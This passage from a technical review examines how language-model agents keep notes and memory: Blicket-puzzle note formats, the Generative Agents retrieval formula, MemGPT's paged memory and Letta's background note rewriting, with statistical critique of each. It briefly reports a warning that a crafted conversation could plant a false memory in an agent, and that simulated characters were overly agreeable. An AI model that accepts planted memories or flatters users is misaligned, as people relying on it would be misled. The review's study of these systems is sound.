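Angelou and colleagues reported that performance increased "monotonically" with the degree of structure in the notes. The counts never fall from one condition to the next, but the zeros in the first three conditions are almost uninformative, because even a perfect reasoner would probably have scored zero or one in each. If the program was equally likely to choose any number of Blickets from three to eight, the best blind guess is to name eight objects, which succeeds once in 54 attempts. The demonstrations barely improve those odds. Under the same assumption, all four switch the machine on in about four puzzles out of five, and in those puzzles the best guess still succeeds only about once in 44.

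The fair baseline is therefore plain chat, where GPT-4 had ten tests and no notes. Fisher's exact test, which suits these small counts, gives the probability of a gap at least as extreme as the observed one if both conditions had the same true success rate.

| Comparison | Perfect trials, out of 25 each | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied format and plain chat | 11 and 0 | 0.0002 |
| Supplied format and informal notes | 11 and 1 | 0.002 |
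| Supplied format and own format | 11 and 3 | 0.03 |
| Own format and plain chat | 3 and 0 | 0.2 |
| Own format and informal notes | 3 and 1 | 0.6 |

The supplied format clearly beat both no notes and informal notes. Its lead over the formats GPT-4 made up for itself is less certain, because a p-value of 0.03 is weak evidence when there are this many pairs to compare. The differences among the other three conditions could easily be chance. An exact test for a rising trend across plain chat, informal notes and GPT-4's own formats (0, 1 and 3 successes) gives a p-value of about 0.12. With 25 trials per condition, the estimates are imprecise, and the true success rate with the supplied format could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 63%.

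A bigger problem with attributing the result to *more* structure is that the supplied format was one of those GPT-4 invented in the own-format trials, so it can't have had more structure than all of them. The difference was that GPT-4 used it in all 25 trials and didn't have to invent one. Choosing the best format from the earlier trials was fair because the later puzzles were new, each generated at random by the program. But the comparison is then between one good format and a mix of formats, so it supports only the narrower claim that a well-chosen format helps a lot.

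The scoring also makes the gaps look larger than they may have been. An answer with eight of the nine objects right counts as a failure, just like one with none right. If GPT-4 classified each object correctly with probability *r*, and its mistakes were independent, it would get a perfect trial with probability *r*⁹. Success rates of 4%, 12% and 44% would then correspond to 70%, 79% and 91% of objects right. Calling every object a Blicket would get about 61% of them right. The mistakes were surely not independent, so these figures are rough, but they suggest steadier improvement than the jump from 1 to 11 perfect trials does.

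### The same facts in a better arrangement

If the notes helped GPT-4 here, they helped by rearranging information it already had. The conversation was in its prompt, and four demonstrations and ten tests should fit easily into 8,192 tokens. GPT-4 had derived every line of the notes from results it could still read.

The extra writing may explain the improvement. GPT-4 did no hidden reasoning before it replied, and the request to update its notes let it reason in writing between tests. The informal-notes condition partly tests this, because GPT-4 got the same request there and solved only one puzzle. That suggests the format mattered, although an informal list may also have led GPT-4 to write less. In a cleaner experiment, GPT-4 would fill in the table after every test, and the experimenter would delete it before the next prompt. If GPT-4 did just as well, the benefit would come from writing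 the notes and not from having them to read.

The notes also lasted for just one puzzle. Only the note format carried over between trials, and the experimenters supplied it. Some newer models, by contrast, set up linked wiki pages for their notes without anyone giving them a layout.

GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, found a similar effect with GPT-4o and other models. Each of their puzzles had two Blickets among four or eight objects, and in half of the puzzles the machine came on only when both Blickets were present. Although the full history was always in the prompt, the models did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse again when both Blickets had to be present.

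To help, GX-Chen and colleagues had the model write different hypotheses as small Python functions, for example that the machine turns on when objects 0 and 7 are both on it. Ordinary software checked each function against the results so far and removed the ones that didn't fit. They asked the model to choose actions that would eliminate as many of the remaining hypotheses as possible. As the starting list grew from 16 hypotheses to 96, the model explored and answered better, and the gap between the two kinds of rule disappeared.

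This list is more reliable than a table that GPT-4 keeps itself, because a program checks it. GPT-4 could write "not a Blicket" in the wrong row and then base the rest of its solution on that error. But the method only works for problems where a program can test each hypothesis automatically, and few research questions allow that.

### Good records and good tests

Good notes don't make up for badly chosen tests. Xu and colleagues compared simple programs on their version of the puzzle, which had nine objects and one to four Blickets. A program that kept an exact record of every answer still possible, but chose its tests at random, solved 34% of the puzzles. Another tested one object at a time without that record and solved 44%. A program that kept the record and tested single objects, always choosing the most uncertain one, solved 84%. It probably fell short of 100% because the limit of ten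 rounds included the four demonstrations, which left too few tests to try everything. Human volunteers solved 98%.

In a later version of the paper, GPT-4 solved 26% of 100 puzzles in plain chat, without notes. The task was easier than the one on which it scored zero out of 25. There were fewer Blickets, so the machine stayed off more often, and GPT-4 got feedback after every guess and could try again if it was wrong.

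The AI Safety Camp results don't separate these two skills. In its 14 failures with the supplied format, GPT-4 may have chosen uninformative tests, drawn a wrong conclusion from good ones, or answered before it had enough evidence. GX-Chen and colleagues measured how well models draw conclusions by giving them the results of a near-optimal series of tests. In the puzzles that needed both Blickets, every model did better with these results than with tests chosen by a language model. Most still fell short of near-perfect scores, so they had trouble drawing conclusions as well as choosing tests.

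Changing the prompt can improve a model's tests even without notes. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) found that language models tend to run tests they expect to confirm their current guess. They tried a remedy from psychology, telling the models to take some property of the last test and try its opposite. On 192 Blicket puzzles with four or eight objects, this instruction raised the success rate of Qwen3-32B from 57% to 86% when the model reasoned before answering. Without that reasoning, the same instruction lowered the rate from 64% to 56%. A prompt that helps one model, or one mode of a model, may not help another, and the same could be true of a format for notes.

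### Newer models on Blicket puzzles

By 2026 the best models could solve small Blicket puzzles without supplied notes. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) let six models and 102 adults run their own tests on four objects, two of them Blickets. GPT-5 identified the Blickets and the rule in all 24 puzzles where either Blicket was enough, and in 22 of the 24 that needed both. The adults succeeded in 48 of 51 and 34 of 51, respectively. DeepSeek-Chat, which doesn't reason at length before it answers, succeeded in 11 of 24 and 1 of 24.

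*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved every standard puzzle, with three or five objects, both with and without a scaffold. The scaffold instructs the model to test single objects, test combinations, weigh the evidence, and then verify. A smaller model monitors the conversation and adds another stage when the rule seems to have changed.

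The AI Safety Camp team, Angelou and colleagues, also suggested that building ontologies might improve performance in a way "largely orthogonal" to a model's size, data and training, though they warned that they had tested too few tasks for broad conclusions. If they are right, structure should help strong models about as much as weak ones, but it had nothing left to add for Sonnet 4.5 on the standard puzzles. None of these later studies used nine objects with up to eight Blickets, so a table might still help a strong model on puzzles of that size. However, a model that reasons at length can also write out the equivalent of a table itself before it answers.

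Structure did help on one harder version of the task. Alderete and colleagues changed the rule without warning partway through a puzzle. When the new rule was easy, the full scaffold and the bare model performed about the same, solving 89% and 87% of puzzles. When the new rule required three particular objects together, the scaffold solved 100% in one set of runs and the bare model 80%, counting only puzzles in which the model kept testing after the change. The scaffold did not reliably help when the order of the objects mattered or when the machine worked only 70% of the time, and it added 30 to 50% to the cost of each puzzle. All four researchers are affiliated with Amigo AI, the company behind the scaffold, so an outside replication would be useful.

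## Generative Agents: retrieving memories by recency, importance and relevance

GPT-4's notes on a Blicket puzzle covered only nine objects, so a program could include all the notes in every prompt. A character in a life simulation produces far more text, most of it trivial. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) proposed a formula for choosing which text to include. Its 25 characters lived in Smallville, a small town in the style of the video game The Sims, and were run by GPT-3.5-turbo because access to GPT-4 was still by invitation only. For two days of game time, they got up, went to work and gossiped. Park and colleagues point out that such verbs are shorthand, since the characters are programs that imitate human behaviour.

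### The memory stream

Each character has a log of short English sentences, called the memory stream. Each entry includes the times it was created and last retrieved. The first entries come from a paragraph the researchers wrote about the character. John Lin's log, for instance, starts with the facts that he runs the pharmacy and has known the couple next door for a few years. After that, the program logs whatever happens within the character's range of vision, including details such as "The refrigerator is empty".

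The whole log did not fit into GPT-3.5's context window, and a summary was too vague to be useful. Park and colleagues asked Isabella Rodriguez, an agent who works at the café, what she was passionate about. The model talked about collaborations and cleanliness when the prompt contained a summary of all her experiences. When the prompt contained a few well-chosen memories instead, it mentioned making people feel welcome and planning a Valentine's Day party.

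To choose those memories, the program scores every entry in three ways. Recency is 0.995 to the power of *h*, where *h* is the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the memory. GPT-3.5 rates importance when the program creates the entry, using whole numbers from 1 (brushing teeth) to 10 (a break-up). For example, it gave tidying a room a 2 and asking a crush out an 8. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the memory and the current situation, as in ordinary vector search.

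The program then rescales each measure so that the lowest value in the log becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and adds them up:

$$\text{score}=\alpha_1\,\text{recency}+\alpha_2\,\text{importance}+\alpha_3\,\text{relevance},\qquad \text{rescaled }x=\frac{x-x_{\min}}{x_{\max}-x_{\min}}$$

Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1. The highest-scoring memories go into the prompt until the space runs out.

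### Three memories at the pharmacy

Suppose a customer asks John for something for hay fever, and his log holds only three memories. The memories and their numbers are invented. Each cell gives the raw value and then the rescaled one.

| Memory | Hours since last retrieved | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John moved the hay fever tablets to the back shelf. | 20 | 0.905 → 0.49 | 4 → 0.43 | 0.85 → 1.00 | 1.92 |
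| The pharmacy door is open. | 1 | 0.995 → 1.00 | 1 → 0.00 | 0.74 → 0.27 | 1.27 |
| John had a bitter argument with his son. | 40 | 0.818 → 0.00 | 8 → 1.00 | 0.70 → 0.00 | 1.00 |

The tablets rank first because they are the most relevant and score reasonably well on recency and importance. Without rescaling, importance would far outweigh recency and relevance, and the argument would rank first with 9.52 against 5.75 for the tablets.

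Rescaling also makes the decay rate matter much less than it seems to. At 0.995 an hour, a memory takes 138 hours to lose half its recency, and the whole simulation lasted 48. Raw recency therefore never fell below about 0.79, but rescaling stretches that range to fill 0 to 1. A memory halfway in age between the newest and a 48-hour-old one gets 0.47, and would get 0.49 with a decay rate of 0.999. A memory's rescaled recency also depends on the other memories in the log. If John had one memory from a month ago, the scores of the three above would become 0.91, 1.00 and 0.82, and recency would barely affect their order.

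Retrieving a memory resets its clock, so memories in regular use stay fresh. Kent had considered something similar for GPTChat.

### Reflections and plans

A character sometimes needs to draw conclusions from its log of observations. Park and colleagues asked a student character named Klaus Mueller whom he would choose to spend an hour with. Given only his observations, the model picked Wolfgang, the dorm neighbour he ran into most often, though the two had never talked about much. The log had no entry stating that Klaus cared about research, or that Maria did too.

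The program fills this gap with reflections. It adds up the importance scores of recent events and starts a reflection when the total passes 150, which happened two or three times per game day.

1. The program gives GPT-3.5 the 100 newest entries and asks for the three "most salient high-level questions" they could answer. One such question was what topic Klaus is passionate about.
2. It uses each question as a search query and retrieves the relevant memories, including older reflections.
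3. It numbers those memories and asks for five insights, each with the numbers of the entries that support it.
4. It saves each insight in the log with pointers to that evidence. One read that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification "(because of 1, 2, 8, 15)".

Klaus chose Maria when the log included reflections. Reflections can cite other reflections, so they form a tree with observations at the bottom and increasingly general statements above them. A person can follow the citations from a conclusion back to its sources, but Park and colleagues describe no automatic check that the sources support it. In *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, Du (2026) warns that one bad entry can pollute a store for many steps. A bad reflection seems especially likely to do that if later reflections build on it. Newer systems do this kind of reflection offline, in a review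 between sessions.

Plans go into the same log. When asked only what Klaus should do at a given moment, the model had him eat lunch at 12, 12:30 and 1. So each morning the program has the model write a plan of five to eight parts, based on a description of the character and a summary of the day before. The program then has the model break the plan into hours and then into steps of 5 to 15 minutes, with the fine detail worked out only for the near future. At each time step, the program also asks the model whether the character should react to what is happening nearby. For example, if John notices his son walking in the garden, the program retrieves what John knows about the son, has John ask about his son's music composition, and rewrites the rest of John's plan.

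### One hundred raters

To find out what each part of the program contributed, Park and colleagues interviewed the characters at the end of the two days. They asked 25 questions, five each on self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions to surprises, and reflection. They also put the same questions to versions of the program with some kinds of memory switched off. For a human comparison, one crowdworker per character watched a replay of that character's life, looked through its log and wrote answers in its voice.

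The raters were 100 people recruited online. Each watched a replay of one character, had access to its log, and read five answers to one question from each category. They ranked the five conditions from most to least believable. Park and colleagues converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system related to chess's Elo ratings that can handle more than two players.

| Condition | Rating | Standard deviation |
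|---|---|---|
| Full program | 29.89 | 0.72 |
| No reflections | 26.88 | 0.69 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 | 0.68 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 | 0.69 |
| No observations, reflections or plans | 21.21 | 0.70 |

If "Generative Agents" used TrueSkill's default settings, as ratings averaging about 25 suggest, a rater would prefer the full program to the version without any memory about 93% of the time, and to the version without reflections about 69% of the time. These percentages are easier to interpret than the paper's effect size of "eight standard deviations", because the standard deviations in its table measure uncertainty about each rating, which shrinks as more raters take part, rather than how much the answers varied.

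A Kruskal-Wallis test, which checks whether the groups' ranks differ at all, gave H(4) = 150.29 and p < 0.001. In pairwise Dunn tests, corrected for multiple comparisons, every difference was significant at p < 0.001 except the one between the crowdworkers and the version with no memory. Kruskal-Wallis assumes independent groups, but each rater ranked all five conditions. The Friedman test suits that design. For 100 complete rankings without ties, its statistic would be about 120, which is still far larger than chance would be likely to produce.

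So the raters clearly preferred characters with more kinds of memory. The win over the crowdworkers is less impressive, because Park and colleagues wanted only basic competence from them and had to have four of the 25 sets of answers rewritten. No condition changed the retrieval formula, so the experiment can't show whether plain vector search over the same log would have done as well.

The ablated versions also drew on logs that the full program had produced. Park and colleagues think this understates the differences, since a character without reflections would have had different experiences, but they did not run the simulation that would test this. Du reports that removing reflection made the characters' behaviour degenerate within 48 simulated hours, and that the full design produced months of coherent social behaviour. Neither claim matches the original experiment, which ran the full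 program for two game days and tested the ablated versions only in interviews.

### How news travelled, and what the run cost

At the start, only Sam Moore had a memory of his plan to run for mayor, and only Isabella had a memory of her Valentine's Day party. When asked two game days later, eight of the 25 characters knew about Sam's candidacy and 13 knew about the party. The researchers found the conversation behind each of these answers in the character's log, so none was a guess. The share of the 300 possible pairs who knew of each other rose from 0.167 (about 50 pairs) to 0.74 (about 222). Of 453 answers about who knew whom, six were made up.

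Isabella invited guests and got Maria to help her decorate. Of the 12 characters who had heard about the party from others, five came. When interviewed, three of the absentees said they had other commitments, such as the painter Rajiv's upcoming show. The other four said they were interested but had not included the party in their plans for the day. They seem to have failed to use a memory from the log when planning, though many people also express interest in an invitation and then don't plan to go.

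All of this comes from one run, which Park and colleagues did not repeat with parts of the memory switched off. The run shows that news can spread through a town built this way, but not how much the spread depended on reflections or on the scoring formula.

The run took several days and cost thousands of dollars. Even at $2,000, that is $40 per character per simulated day. At GPT-4's prices, the same run would have cost tens of thousands. *Lyfe Agents*, published in October 2023, aimed to implement the same idea more cheaply. It also interviewed its characters before and after a simulation to measure what had changed.

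### Missed and embellished memories

Sometimes the program failed to retrieve the right memory. Asked about the election, Rajiv said he hadn't been following it closely, even though he had heard about Sam's candidacy. Tom wasn't sure whether there was a Valentine's Day party, but he was sure he had to discuss the election with Isabella there. The program had retrieved his plan for the party but not his memory of hearing about it. Since the formula scores each memory separately, it can easily return just one of two memories that make sense only together.

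In other cases the model added details. Isabella correctly said that Sam was running but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which nobody had told her. Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*, confusing a character in the log with the economist in GPT-3.5's training data. Complete inventions were rare. Park and colleagues also warn that someone could plant a false memory through a carefully worded conversation.

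More memories could make the characters behave more oddly. As they learned about more places, some started having lunch at the bar, which the researchers had intended for the evening. Others entered shops after closing time, or walked into an occupied single bathroom because they assumed a dormitory bathroom could hold several people. The characters were also too agreeable, probably because of how OpenAI had trained the model. Isabella rarely turned down suggestions for her party, which included a Shakespeare reading and a networking event, and eventually said she was very interested in literature.

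### Believable and correct

Believability is an old goal in the design of game characters, and Park and colleagues compare their agents to Disney's animated characters. It may be the right thing to measure for a game, but it is a poor measure of memory, because people also forget and embellish things, so an agent that does the same can still seem human. Rajiv's answer about the election is believable even though it is a retrieval failure. The raters could have checked it against his log, but their instructions were to judge believability, not accuracy.

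The interviews also don't test problem solving. An agent can say what it would do if breakfast were burning without using its memory, and there is no correct answer to whom Klaus would like to spend time with. In the Blicket experiment, by contrast, a plausible mistake counted as a failure. No one in Smallville had to solve a problem or get better at a task. The ratings therefore support a claim about consistent characters, but other experiments would be needed to show that the same log helps a model reason.

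### The formula after 2023

Developers quickly turned the formula into standard software components. Students in CS 222, a Stanford course on AI agents and simulations, program the three scores themselves. LangChain's Time-Weighted Retriever keeps recency and relevance but drops importance and the rescaling. With the same decay rate, the memory of the hay fever tablets would outscore that of the open door by only 1.755 to 1.735, because raw recency and similarity vary so little among these memories.

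Researchers have also adapted this retrieval method. *GATSim* (2025), a simulation of city traffic, combines recency and importance with three kinds of matching: by keyword, by meaning, and by place and time. *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) still has a language model rate the importance of each memory and retrieves by a weighted score. But developers are moving away from hand-set rules. According to *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), they increasingly use reinforcement learning to train models to decide what to keep in the context window, rewarding choices that lead to good results.

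### Simulating real people from interviews

In 2024 some of the same researchers replaced invented characters with real people, which gave them correct answers to compare with. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. A model then used each transcript to predict that person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of attitudes and living conditions. The participants took the survey again two weeks later, to show how consistent they were themselves. The researchers have since rerun the study with Claude Opus 5.5:

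| Source of the prediction | Matches with the person's answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model with age, gender, race, ideology and party | 60.4% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The memory design has become much simpler. The 2024 version, which ran on GPT-4o, still used reflections. The model took notes on each transcript as a psychologist, a behavioural economist, a political scientist and a demographer, and for each question the program added the notes of the most suitable "expert" to the full transcript. The Claude version puts the transcript into the prompt with no reflections or retrieval. A typical prompt has about 21,000 tokens, which is more than two and a half times the standard GPT-4's limit but a small part of a current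 context window.

Dropping the reflections seems to have lowered accuracy only slightly. For 50 of the participants, GPT-4o with the transcript alone got 66% right, compared with 67% for the 2024 version with reflections. The two runs used different releases of GPT-4o, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reflections. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-6.1 Sol, with the same transcript and prompt, added five points. A bullet-point summary of the interview worked nearly as well as the full text, at 68.7% with Claude.

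Even with the interviews, the simulations predicted people's choices in economic games played for real money no better than the sample average did. With survey answers added, the model still exaggerated the effects in five psychology experiments by a median factor of 4.9. A 2026 critique by Peng and colleagues had called such simulations "funhouse mirrors", and Park and colleagues reproduced part of it. Simulations built from demographic facts agreed more with a generic simulated person (75%) than with the individual they were meant to represent (61%). Adding the interview and survey answers reversed this, with 64% agreement with the generic person and 73% with the individual. Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, although they designed the study and collected the data before that.

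## MemGPT: letting the model move text in and out of its context window

Smallville used a fixed formula to choose which memories the language model received. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) lets the model choose, by giving a model such as GPT-4 commands to search its past messages, edit its notes and save text for later. According to Letta, the company that grew out of the project, MemGPT began at the University of California, Berkeley, as an attempt to improve the memory of Discord chatbots.

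### Fast memory and disk

MemGPT's design copies virtual memory, which operating systems have used for decades. When programs need more room than a computer's fast memory (RAM) has, the operating system moves blocks of data, called pages, between RAM and the larger disk, so each program runs as if it had one large memory. In MemGPT, the context window corresponds to RAM, and two databases outside the model correspond to the disk.

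| Part | Contents | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions (in the prompt) | How the memory works and which commands exist | Nothing |
| Working context (in the prompt) | Key facts about the user and about the character the chatbot plays, in a block of fixed size | The model, by command |
| Message queue (in the prompt) | Recent messages, command results and warnings, after a summary of older messages | The software |
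| Recall storage (outside) | Every message so far | The software |
| Archival storage (outside) | Documents and any other text worth keeping | The model, by command |

When the window is about 70% full, the software adds a warning to the queue so that the model can save anything important to the working context or archival storage. When the window is full, the software removes the oldest messages, for example half a window's worth, and has the model write a new summary from the previous summary and the removed messages. The removed messages stay in recall storage, where the model can search for them. For the standard GPT-4, the warning would come at about 5,700 tokens, and removing half a window's worth would free about 4,100 tokens, or some 80 messages at the 50 tokens per message that Packer and colleagues assume.

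Every reply from the model is a tool call, even a message to the user. The model can add a flag called a heartbeat request to a call, which makes the software run the model again as soon as the call finishes. This lets the model search, read the results and search again before answering. Without the flag, it stops until the next event, which may be a new message, a warning or a timer. The software returns long search results a page at a time so they don't overflow the context window.

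When a program asks for data that is not in RAM, the computer detects this and the operating system fetches the page automatically. MemGPT has no such mechanism, so the model has to work out from the prompt that something is missing and then search for it. Du calls the resulting failure "memory blindness", in which an agent has stored a fact but has no sign that it exists, and adds that such failures tend to go unnoticed because the agent answers without the fact.

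### A correction in June, a dinner in September

Suppose MemGPT runs the restaurant assistant from the first section. In March, GPT-4 wrote "Maya is allergic to peanuts" in the working context. It also used archival storage to save a list of places she should avoid, including a satay bar. The command names below come from Letta's documentation for the original design, *MemGPT agents (legacy)*.

1. In June, Maya writes that her doctor has cleared her to eat peanuts. The software adds her message to the queue, saves a copy in recall storage and runs GPT-4 on the whole prompt.
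2. GPT-4 replies with `core_memory_replace`, giving the old line and a new one, "Maya can eat peanuts (cleared by her doctor in June)". It includes a heartbeat request.
3. The software checks the command, changes the line, adds a confirmation to the queue and runs GPT-4 again. If the command had failed, the software would have returned the error and run the model again anyway, so that it could correct the mistake.
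4. GPT-4 uses `send_message` to tell Maya that it has updated her notes. This time there is no heartbeat request, so it stops.
5. Over the summer, Maya sends a few hundred more messages. The queue overflows several times, and the June exchange drops out of the prompt. The summary may or may not mention peanuts, but the working context stays in place.
6. In September, Maya asks for somewhere to eat on Friday. The corrected line is already in the prompt, so GPT-4 can suggest a dish with peanuts without searching for anything.

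If Maya then asks exactly what the doctor told her, GPT-4 has to call `conversation_search` and perhaps read through several pages of results, which will probably include her March message about the allergy. The satay bar is also still on the list in archival storage, because the June command changed only one line. If GPT-4 consults that list on Friday, it may rule out a restaurant that Maya could now enjoy, and she would have no way of knowing why.

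### Recall of past conversations

Packer and colleagues first tested whether MemGPT could answer questions about old conversations. They used 500 written chats in which pairs of people played invented characters. Each chat had five sessions of about a dozen messages. For each chat, a language model wrote a question that only someone who had taken part could answer. In an example the model was given, one character asks the other where they had lunch when they went surfing, and the answer is Taco Bell. Another model graded the replies.

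| Model | With a summary of the past sessions | With MemGPT | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.7% | 66.9% | 28.2 |
| GPT-4 | 32.1% | 92.5% | 60.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 35.3% | 93.4% | 58.1 |

The marking was generous, since the instructions were to accept any answer that touched on the same topic as the correct one. But lenient marking doesn't explain the gain, because GPT-4 also rose from 0.296 to 0.814 on a separate measure of how much of the expected wording appeared in the reply.

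Different instructions may explain some of MemGPT's advantage. The models with only a summary had to reply "NO ANSWER" if they lacked the information, which could only lose them points, while MemGPT was told to give its best guess. The summary was also a weak baseline, since it could easily leave out details needed to answer a question, such as the lunch at Taco Bell.

In a smaller test, MemGPT wrote the opening message of a new session, and the researchers measured how closely the message matched the facts about the character. MemGPT with GPT-4 scored 0.868, compared with 0.800 for openers written by people. MemGPT's messages were longer and covered more of those facts, which raises the score on this measure. The researchers did not run this test on any model without MemGPT, so it doesn't show what the memory added.

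### Questions over documents

The second experiment used 50 questions from the collection of Google queries that Liu and colleagues had used in *Lost in the Middle*. The models without MemGPT received the top Wikipedia passages from a single vector search. MemGPT had the full set of passages in archival storage and could search it any number of times, using its own wording.

The passage with the answer often came below the first dozen results, so GPT-4 without MemGPT did poorly with a few passages and better with more, until they no longer fitted in the window. Shortening each passage made room for more but lowered accuracy, because the cuts sometimes removed the answer. MemGPT's accuracy stayed level as the number of passages grew, and was about the same with GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. However, MemGPT searched the same full collection in every case, which makes its steady accuracy less impressive.

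MemGPT could have kept paging through the search results until it reached the right passage, but it often stopped before the results ran out, even though it was told that the answer was always there. Stopping early limits the benefit of a larger store.

The marking was also inconsistent, because the prompt for the models without MemGPT said that "INSUFFICIENT INFORMATION" would count as a correct reply, but the judge's instructions were to mark it wrong. With only 50 questions, a score of 60% would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The experiment is good evidence that letting a model search more than once helps, but it can't reliably measure how much.

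### Chained lookups

The third experiment used 140 pairs of long random codes, about 8,000 tokens in total. Given one code of a pair, the key, the model had to return the other, the value. Sometimes the value was itself the key of another pair, and the model had to keep looking up values until it reached one that was not a key. In one example, the key 831…ea5 has the value 5b8…4c3, which is the key for f37…617. When MemGPT searched for that last code, it found only the pair in which that code was the value, so the chain was finished. The researchers used chains that required up to four extra lookups and tested 30 different arrangements of the pairs.

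GPT-3.5 scored zero with one extra link, usually because it returned the first value it found. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo fell to zero by three links. With MemGPT, GPT-4's score did not fall as the chain got longer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo also improved with MemGPT but began to fail at two links, because they stopped before making enough lookups.

MemGPT helped here by splitting a long problem into short steps, with one search for each. It can't have helped by adding room, because the list was chosen to fit GPT-4's window, and GPT-4 Turbo's was sixteen times as large. The result resembles the Blicket experiment, in which GPT-4 did much better once a table held facts already in the conversation. Some of the benefit might have been available without any store, since the plain models were prompted for the final value without being told to write out each lookup on the way.

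### Why the weaker model gained less

GPT-3.5 gained less than half as much as GPT-4 on the recall test, and with MemGPT it also did much worse than GPT-4 on the documents. Packer and colleagues blame its limited ability to use tool calls. Small differences in reliability grow quickly when a task needs several calls in a row. A model that gets each call right 95% of the time will get four in a row right about 81% of the time. At 70% per call, that falls to 24%.

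GPT-4 Turbo did better than GPT-4 on the chained lookups without MemGPT but worse with it, so the models can't be ranked simply by strength. Reading a list well and persisting with a search tool seem to be partly separate skills. *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2025), by the MemGPT team at Letta, argues that a model's skill with its tools matters more than the type of search behind them.

The store still helped GPT-3.5, which scored twice as high on the recall test with MemGPT as GPT-4 did with a summary. However, this comparison has the same problem with the instructions and leaves out the simplest alternative.

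### What happened when models read the whole conversation

In *Zep*, Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025) tried that alternative, pasting all five sessions into the prompt, while testing their own commercial memory service. GPT-4 Turbo answered 94.4% of the questions correctly this way, compared with MemGPT's published 93.4%.

| What the model received | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
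| The summary in the MemGPT experiment | 35.3% | |
| A summary of each session | 78.6% | 88.0% |
| MemGPT's search results | 93.4% | |
| The whole conversation | 94.4% | 98.0% |
| Zep's search results | 94.8% | 98.2% |

A difference of one percentage point is five questions out of 500, which could easily be chance, and the two teams used different releases of GPT-4 Turbo. Zep's lead over giving the model the whole conversation is even smaller, at two questions with GPT-4 Turbo and one with GPT-4o mini. Rasmussen and colleagues acknowledge that the test is too easy to tell memory systems apart. They also found many of its questions ambiguous, such as one about a "favorite drink to relax with" when nobody in the chat had described a drink that way.

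They point out that 60 messages fit easily into current context windows. The messages would also have fitted into GPT-4's window at launch, which Packer and colleagues estimated had room for about 140 messages after the instructions. So the recall test compared MemGPT with a poor summary, even though every model tested could have been given the full text. A better summary alone more than doubled the score. The 60-point gain measures MemGPT's advantage over the poor summary, but it is very weak evidence of how much a model needs a store.

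The case for an external store depends on longer histories. At 50 tokens a message, a window of 128,000 tokens holds about 2,600 messages. Someone who exchanges 100 messages a day with an assistant would fill it in less than a month, and a million-token window in under seven months. An agent that reads web pages or code would fill either window much sooner. Once the window is full, the system has to select or summarize what it keeps there.

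A store can help even before then. On LongMemEval, a later test with histories of about 115,000 tokens, Rasmussen and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered 71.2% of questions correctly with Zep, compared with 60.2% when given the full text. Using Zep also cut the response time from 28.9 seconds to 2.6. They couldn't get MemGPT to work on that test, so the result supports external memory in general and not MemGPT's way of managing it. GPT-4o is also an old model, and the best newer models lose much less accuracy on long texts.

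### Letta and the work between sessions

The founders turned the project into a company, Letta, in September 2024. BigDATAwire's *Letta Emerges from Stealth with $10M to Build AI Agents* (2024) reported a $10 million first investment round led by the venture firm Felicis. Since then, "MemGPT" has referred to the design and "Letta" to the company and its software.

In April 2025, Letta described three problems with its own MemGPT design in a blog post, *Sleep-time Compute*. An agent could be slow because it managed its memory while the user waited. It could also be less reliable because it had to handle memory commands and ordinary tools together. Its notes could become disorganised because it added them a little at a time.

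Letta's solution was to divide the work between two agents. The first talks to the user and can search the stores, but it can't edit the notes in its prompt. The second rewrites those notes in the background. Because nobody is waiting for it, the second agent can use a slower and stronger model. For example, GPT-4.1 can rewrite the notes while GPT-4o mini talks to the user. For Maya, the second agent could take the satay bar off the list on the evening after her message. But it could also replace a correct note with a wrong one.

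In *Sleep-time Compute*, the research paper behind the post, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) tested whether such work in advance helps. They split mathematics problems into a background text and a question. Before the question arrived, the model could rewrite the background up to ten times, adding any conclusions that might be useful. It then answered the question from the rewritten version.

One of their problems lists the toys that Sofia gets out for her brother: 33 blocks, 5 stuffed animals, twice as many action figures as those two combined, 12 crayons, 9 pages of 13 stickers and 28 stacking rings. A new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 320. A model can work out in advance that there were 271 items before the balls:

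$$33+5+76+12+117+28=271$$

When the question turns out to be how many balls were in the tube, only 320 − 271 = 49 is left to do.

On grade-school problems like this one and on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the models needed about a fifth as many tokens after the question to reach the same accuracy. Doing more work in advance raised accuracy by up to 13% on the school problems and 18% on AIME. On the school problems, though, five parallel rewrites generally worked better than ten. When the models could use many tokens after the question, the ordinary method did slightly better, perhaps because the rewritten text contained distracting material. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, gained little on AIME.

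It also helped if the question was easy to predict. Sofia's total is an obvious thing to calculate. In another problem, two people are walking to a shop with limited time, but the fact that they had already wasted 48 minutes getting coffee appears only in the question, so preparation could not have supplied it.

Lin and colleagues also reported that the average cost of a question fell by up to 2.5 times when ten questions shared the same background. This depends on their assumption that a token costs ten times as much while a user is waiting. If the advance work takes *s* tokens, each answer then takes *b* tokens, and there are *N* questions, the cost per question is

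$$\frac{s}{N}+10b$$

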